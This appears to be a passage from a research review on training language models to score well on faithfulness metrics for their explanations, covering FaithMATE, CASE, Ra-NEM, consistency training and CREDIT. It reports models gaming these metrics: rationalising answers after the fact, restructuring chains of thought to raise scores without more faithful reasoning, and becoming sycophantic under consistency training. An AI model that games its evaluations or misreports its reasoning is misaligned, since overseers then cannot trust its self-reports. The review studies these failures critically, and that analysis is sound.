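Sun and colleagues ran this test on chains of thought with a procedure called FaithMATE:

1. Sample 40 chains for each question.
2. Score them with one metric, and keep the best and the worst.
3. Train the model, either by imitation of the best chain or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses both.
4. Generate new chains and score them with all the metrics.

For a best chain w and a worst chain l, DPO minimises

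loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − log( p(l) / p₀(l) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds.

The models were Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The questions came from OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Four of the six metrics alter the text: early answering, adding mistakes, filler tokens and paraphrasing. The fifth, unlearning, measures the share of steps that change the answer when they are erased from the weights. The sixth, CC-SHAP, was used only for evaluation because it was too slow to train on.

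DPO raised the metric it targeted in 29 of 30 cases, and imitation did so in 26 of 30. These are the results for the other metrics:

| Trained on | Measured with | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| A text-altering metric | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text-altering metrics and CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Text-altering metrics and CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
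| A text-altering metric | Another text-altering metric, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A text-altering metric | Another text-altering metric, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

Scores that changed at random would rise about half the time, so there seems to be some transfer. CC-SHAP also rose in 42 of the 48 runs that trained on a text-altering metric. But the gains are small. On OpenBookQA, before this training, erasing a step changed the answer for about 19% of steps on average. Training on filler tokens raised that share by 4.0 percentage points, and training on unlearning itself raised it by 4.8.

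Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more dependable training target. The first three rows don't really support this. The count of 23 out of 25 leaves out one exceptionally poor Llama run, in which four of the five scores fell. With that run included, unlearning training raised the other scores in 48 of 60 cases (80%), compared with 83% in the opposite direction.

A better comparison uses only the four text-altering metrics, and it shows a modest advantage for unlearning. Training on unlearning raised these metrics in 75% of cases (36 of 48, again including the poor run), while training on another text-altering metric raised them in 67% (96 of 144).

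Five of the eight cases where text-based training lowered the unlearning score came from Gemma on LogiQA, and all five confidence intervals exclude zero. A metric may therefore transfer well on average but badly for a particular model and task.

### What the training rewarded

To see what had changed, Sun and colleagues read the Qwen chains whose scores had risen most on OpenBookQA. When several text-altering metrics rose together, it was usually because the chain now supported the model's answer.

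One question is about which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, the reasoning in the chain supported dry brake pads, but the model answered A, wet brake pads. After training, the model answered A again, this time with a chain stating that water increases friction because it "acts as a bonding agent". The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new chain fits the answer better, but its physics is wrong, and the model could have chosen A first and then made up the reason.

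Other gains were specific to one metric. Before training, the chain of thought for a question about inherited fur colour gave the decisive fact at the start. After training, it went through the options first, and its early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues describe this as a reduction in post-hoc rationalisation. But early answering cuts off part of the chain, so moving the decisive fact later can raise the score even if the model reaches its answer in the same way as before.

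For the adding-mistakes metric, the chains mainly became less repetitive, and their average length fell from 899 to 730 characters. This probably raised the score because the model had fewer correct statements to use in overruling an inserted error. The gains on the unlearning metric were harder to see in the text. Some chains referred more explicitly to the fact supplied with the question, but one gained 0.77 though its text hardly changed.

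The shared gains could also come from a shared bias, because every metric here except paraphrasing and CC-SHAP gives a higher score to a model that changes its answer more easily. Such a model should do worse on the paraphrasing metric.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Training on the adding-mistakes metric lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Across all 36 runs that trained on a text-altering metric other than paraphrasing, the paraphrasing score improved in 19, about what would be expected by chance.

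The pattern was clearer when Sun and colleagues combined the weight changes from two training runs in one model. For Llama on OpenBookQA, combining the changes from early-answering and filler-token training raised the early-answering score from 0.121 to 0.376 and the filler-token score from 0.155 to 0.380. The paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. All six combinations they tried on Llama did worse on paraphrasing than the untrained model.

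But this can't be the whole explanation. Training on paraphrasing rewards a model for keeping its answer, which shouldn't make it easier to sway, yet it raised the other text-altering scores in 26 of 36 cases.

The scores may also have risen because almost any training on these chains would raise them. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points for each metric, though accuracy on LogiQA barely changed on average. If training makes a model more confident in its answer after reading a complete chain, damaging that chain can produce a larger drop in the answer's probability. Training a model on randomly chosen chains would show how much of the gain comes from choosing them by a faithfulness metric.

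### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the question influences the answer only through the chain. Ordinary language models can violate this because they read both the question and the chain when they write the answer. CASE tries to prevent this in two stages.

The first stage is fine-tuning on worked solutions, together with three altered versions of them:

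- the same question with a chain that argues for a different answer, and that answer as the target
- a question with a misleading hint from an "MIT professor", but the original chain and answer
- the original chain and answer without the question

The second stage blocks attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier words, from the answer to the question. Multiple-choice options stay visible, and on true-or-false questions the block covers 80% of the question's words.

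They combine four scores into one. FT is the filler-token score and EA the early-answering score. CIE is how often the answer changes when a chain for another answer replaces the original, and CDE is how often it changes when the question changes but the chain doesn't. CDE should be low and the others high:

overall score = ( FT × EA × CIE × (1 − CDE) )^¼

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy:

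| | Accuracy | FT | EA | CIE | CDE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

CASE had the best overall score in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, and it was more accurate than the untrained model in 11 of them. The accuracy gains may have come from the worked solutions, which a stronger model wrote.

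Almost all of the improvement in faithfulness scores came from the mask, and much of it was predictable. When dots replace the chain and the mask hides the question, the model has direct access to little except the options when it answers. A model guessing among four options would change its answer 75% of the time, so a filler-token score of 0.636 is weak evidence that the original chain described the model's reasoning.

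None of the four measures was really held out. The altered training examples closely resemble the tests behind CIE and CDE, and the mask directly affects filler tokens and early answering. Testing on new datasets doesn't solve this, because the mask applies there too. CASE averaged 0.650 on datasets it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.366 for the untrained models. Three earlier training methods averaged between 0.310 and 0.365, so any gains on their own training data didn't carry over to new datasets.

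The mask also leaves an indirect route from the question to the answer. As the model writes the chain, its internal activity at each word can carry information about the question, and the model can use that activity when it answers. A model could therefore work out the answer internally while writing something irrelevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this route but count it as influence through the chain.

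A result on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, suggests that the route matters. With the whole question masked, replacing it still changed 65% of Llama's answers. Random guessing would change 50%, so the new question was probably influencing the answer somehow. As masking increased from none of the question to all of it, the filler-tokens score improved from 0.326 to 0.950 and the early-answering score from 0.222 to 0.739, but CIE fell from 0.992 to 0.746 and CDE worsened from 0.226 to 0.650.

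The most direct way to meet the definition is to delete the question and have the model answer from the text of the chain. Wang and colleagues tried this on ARC Easy, and the overall score was only 0.374. Replacing the question still changed 20% of the answers, even though the model should no longer have been able to see it. Random sampling or changes to the answer options might explain this. But if a procedure that almost guarantees faithfulness by their definition scores far below one that lets the model answer without relying on the chain, the overall score is a poor measure of that definition.

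### Training an explainer for images

With image attributions, researchers can train the explainer without changing the classifier. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this for insertion and deletion curves. Because the classifier is fixed, its accuracy can't change, and it can't learn to recognise the test the way the wrapped model did in the attack on comprehensiveness.

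An insertion curve starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of importance, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A deletion curve tracks the same probability as the most important pixels turn black. The faithfulness score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. If x_k is the image with only its top k pixels intact, and d is the number of pixels, then

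insertion area = (1/d) × Σ p(predicted class | x_k), summed over k = 1 to d

Because this is an average over k, training can sample a few values of k at random and try to increase those probabilities. A tiny change in one pixel's importance usually leaves the top k the same, so it provides no gradient for training. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise to the importance values and use a smooth approximation to the selection. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the ranking from the classifier's internal activations.

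Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, ahead of eight other methods. It came first on three, but fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE, which tries many masks on each image. The paper suggests that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts the ranking in one pass and can't correct it by testing the classifier on that image.

They also report three measures that they didn't optimise:

- **Stability under slight noise.** Ra-NEM had the best average of the nine methods. But a map that always highlights the centre of the image would be perfectly stable too.
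- **Change when the classifier's weights are randomised.** The maps before and after had an average rank correlation of 0.051, and a value near zero counts as a pass. However, randomising the classifier also scrambles the activity that Ra-NEM reads, so its map would probably change whether or not it had been faithful.
- **The share of the image that must go before the predicted class changes.** On the classifier ResNet50, this was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE.

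The last measure comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but it isn't fully independent of the training. It blacks out pixels, and black was one of the three replacements used in training, along with blur and random noise.

Møller and colleagues also compared faithfulness scores computed with each of the three replacements. For another classifier, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 with black, 0.163 with noise and 0.063 with blur. The ranking held each time, but Ra-NEM had been trained with all three replacements. The neighbour-based fill from ROAD would be a better test, because Ra-NEM hasn't learned which pixels to keep when that fill replaces the rest.

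A single ranking may also be unable to do well at every size. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.6 when given A, alone or with one other feature, and 0.9 when given B and C together. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C. No ranking puts both sets at the top, so training on the area can only produce a compromise. Møller and colleagues accept that real models often behave like this, but reply that any explanation consisting of one importance map has the same limitation.

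### The argument for training on consistency

The best argument for training on such signals is that ordinary training grades one response at a time, which makes faithfulness hard to teach. If a user suggests an answer and the model agrees without mentioning the suggestion, a grader can't tell from that response alone whether the model left anything out. The grader also needs to see how the model answers without the suggestion.

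Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose grading related responses together. A function φ might be 0 if two responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training would raise its average:

average of φ( x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ )

Here x₁ and x₂ are related inputs, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's responses to them. To check a chain of thought, the experimenter changes a factor that the model described as decisive in the chain and tests whether the answer changes as the chain implies. To check expressed confidence, the experimenter uses a proper scoring rule to compare the stated probability with the share of repeated answers that are right.

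They argue that this is easier than it sounds. Judging whether two responses are consistent is usually easier than writing the correct response, and a language model can often do the judging. Many of these checks don't require the right answer, though calibration does. The model already produces both the description and the behaviour, so training only has to connect them rather than teach an entirely new behaviour.

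They also point out that models trained to follow instructions learn to follow kinds of instructions that weren't in their training data, and they hope consistency will generalise in the same way. A model that could reliably predict its own behaviour would be easier to audit, which might justify some loss of accuracy.

This is a good answer to the worry that a score becomes meaningless once it is optimised. If an explanation correctly predicts what the model does in a wide range of new experiments, it's useful even if the model learned to write it to get a high score. The argument is weaker when the checks are few or predictable. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, so they would also train for helpfulness and specificity. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

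### Learning to report what mattered

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea called CREDIT. A model receives a question with some outside information, such as a user's suggested answer. It must end its response by naming the information it relied on or writing "none".

To find the correct label, they ask the question four more times without the information. If the model originally gave the suggested answer but gives it at most once without the suggestion, the suggestion was influential. If it gives that answer at least three times anyway, or didn't follow the suggestion in the first place, the suggestion wasn't influential. They drop the cases in between. They then replace only the model's final statement with the correct one and fine-tune the model on the result. Their score is

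balanced accuracy = ½ × ( share of influential items it names + share of other items it doesn't name )

A model scores 0.5 if it names every suggestion or none of them. This corrects a weakness of the usual hint test, which a model could pass by mentioning every hint. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions but also 23% of the others.

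Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, with little change in the accuracy of its answers. Training on shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. When the model was trained instead to acknowledge influential suggestions in its chain of thought, it scored 0.74 there but still 0.50 in its final statement, so improving one kind of self-report may not improve another.

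The 0.86 overstates how much the model learned about itself, because the simple rule of naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where that rule is no better than guessing. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on these answers, which is better evidence that it had learned to recognise influence.

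CREDIT trained on four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The results for Qwen3-8B in settings outside the training were mixed:

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the question's metadata | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Suggestion from a claimed expert | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Long passages arguing for a wrong answer | 0.66 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
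| Two sources with conflicting answers | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The range for long passages covers three training runs. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the templates, the gain for metadata shrank from 0.24 to 0.04. When sources conflicted and the influential one was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time, even though they had trained on that kind of source.

The results depended heavily on how varied the training was. Training on user suggestions alone raised the score for suggestions to 0.82 but lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. The model had mostly learned either to name a user's suggestion or to name nothing.

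These tests show transfer to new situations, but they all use the same measure. The model may have learned to guess which questions it would get wrong without help, rather than to detect what had influenced it. Zhou and colleagues say they haven't shown introspection. Training made the final statement more accurate, but in responses where the chain of thought contained a draft of that statement, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, up from 2% before training.

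### Safeguards

The most common safeguard is to evaluate with a metric that wasn't used in training. This metric should rely on different assumptions from the trained one, so the filler-token test is a weak check on a model trained on the early-answering test. The paraphrasing test is a better check, and testing whether explanations help an observer predict the model's behaviour is better still.

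A held-out metric also stops being held out if researchers use it to choose among trained models. Suppose 20 training runs produce equally faithful models, and the held-out score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.019 above the average by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by evaluating the chosen model on a final metric that nobody looked at before the choice.

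Planted tests are stronger because their answers are known, but they too have to stay out of training. They also have to differ in kind from the training examples. The suggestion-only model from Zhou and colleagues would have looked excellent on new user suggestions, and only the tool outputs revealed the problem. Experimenters also need to confirm that the planted influence still affects the model's answers after training. If the model has become less likely to follow hints, the few cases where it still does may be unusual.

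Even a well-tested metric needs testing again on the trained model. Wang and colleagues chose the filler tokens and early answering metrics partly because both had done well on causal diagnosticity. But that benchmark compares two explanations for the same model, so the effect of the filler dots nearly cancels out. The effect doesn't cancel in CASE, which compares different models.

Suppose an ordinary model and a masked model write the same chain of thought, and both give their answer a probability of 0.95 after reading it. When dots replace the chain, the ordinary model still gives 0.93, but the masked model gives 0.30. Their filler-token scores, the drops in probability, are 0.02 and 0.65, even though the chain is identical and may describe both models equally badly. The metric could be misleading here even if it passed the original benchmark.

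Training can also make a high score less informative while raising the average score. Take the earlier example in which 60% of explanations are faithful, and a metric gives high scores to 80% of the faithful ones and 20% of the unfaithful ones. Overall, 56% score high, and 86% of those are faithful. Suppose training doesn't make any explanation more faithful, but raises the two rates to 90% and 60%. Now 78% score high, but only 69% of those are faithful. Someone who saw only the scores would think the explanations had improved.

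To detect this, researchers would have to re-estimate both rates with new planted cases after each substantial round of training. Adding a different metric also helps, but it can be slow. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the filler-token test took 0.04 seconds per question and unlearning took 20 minutes. At that speed, testing 500 questions by unlearning would take about a week on one processor.
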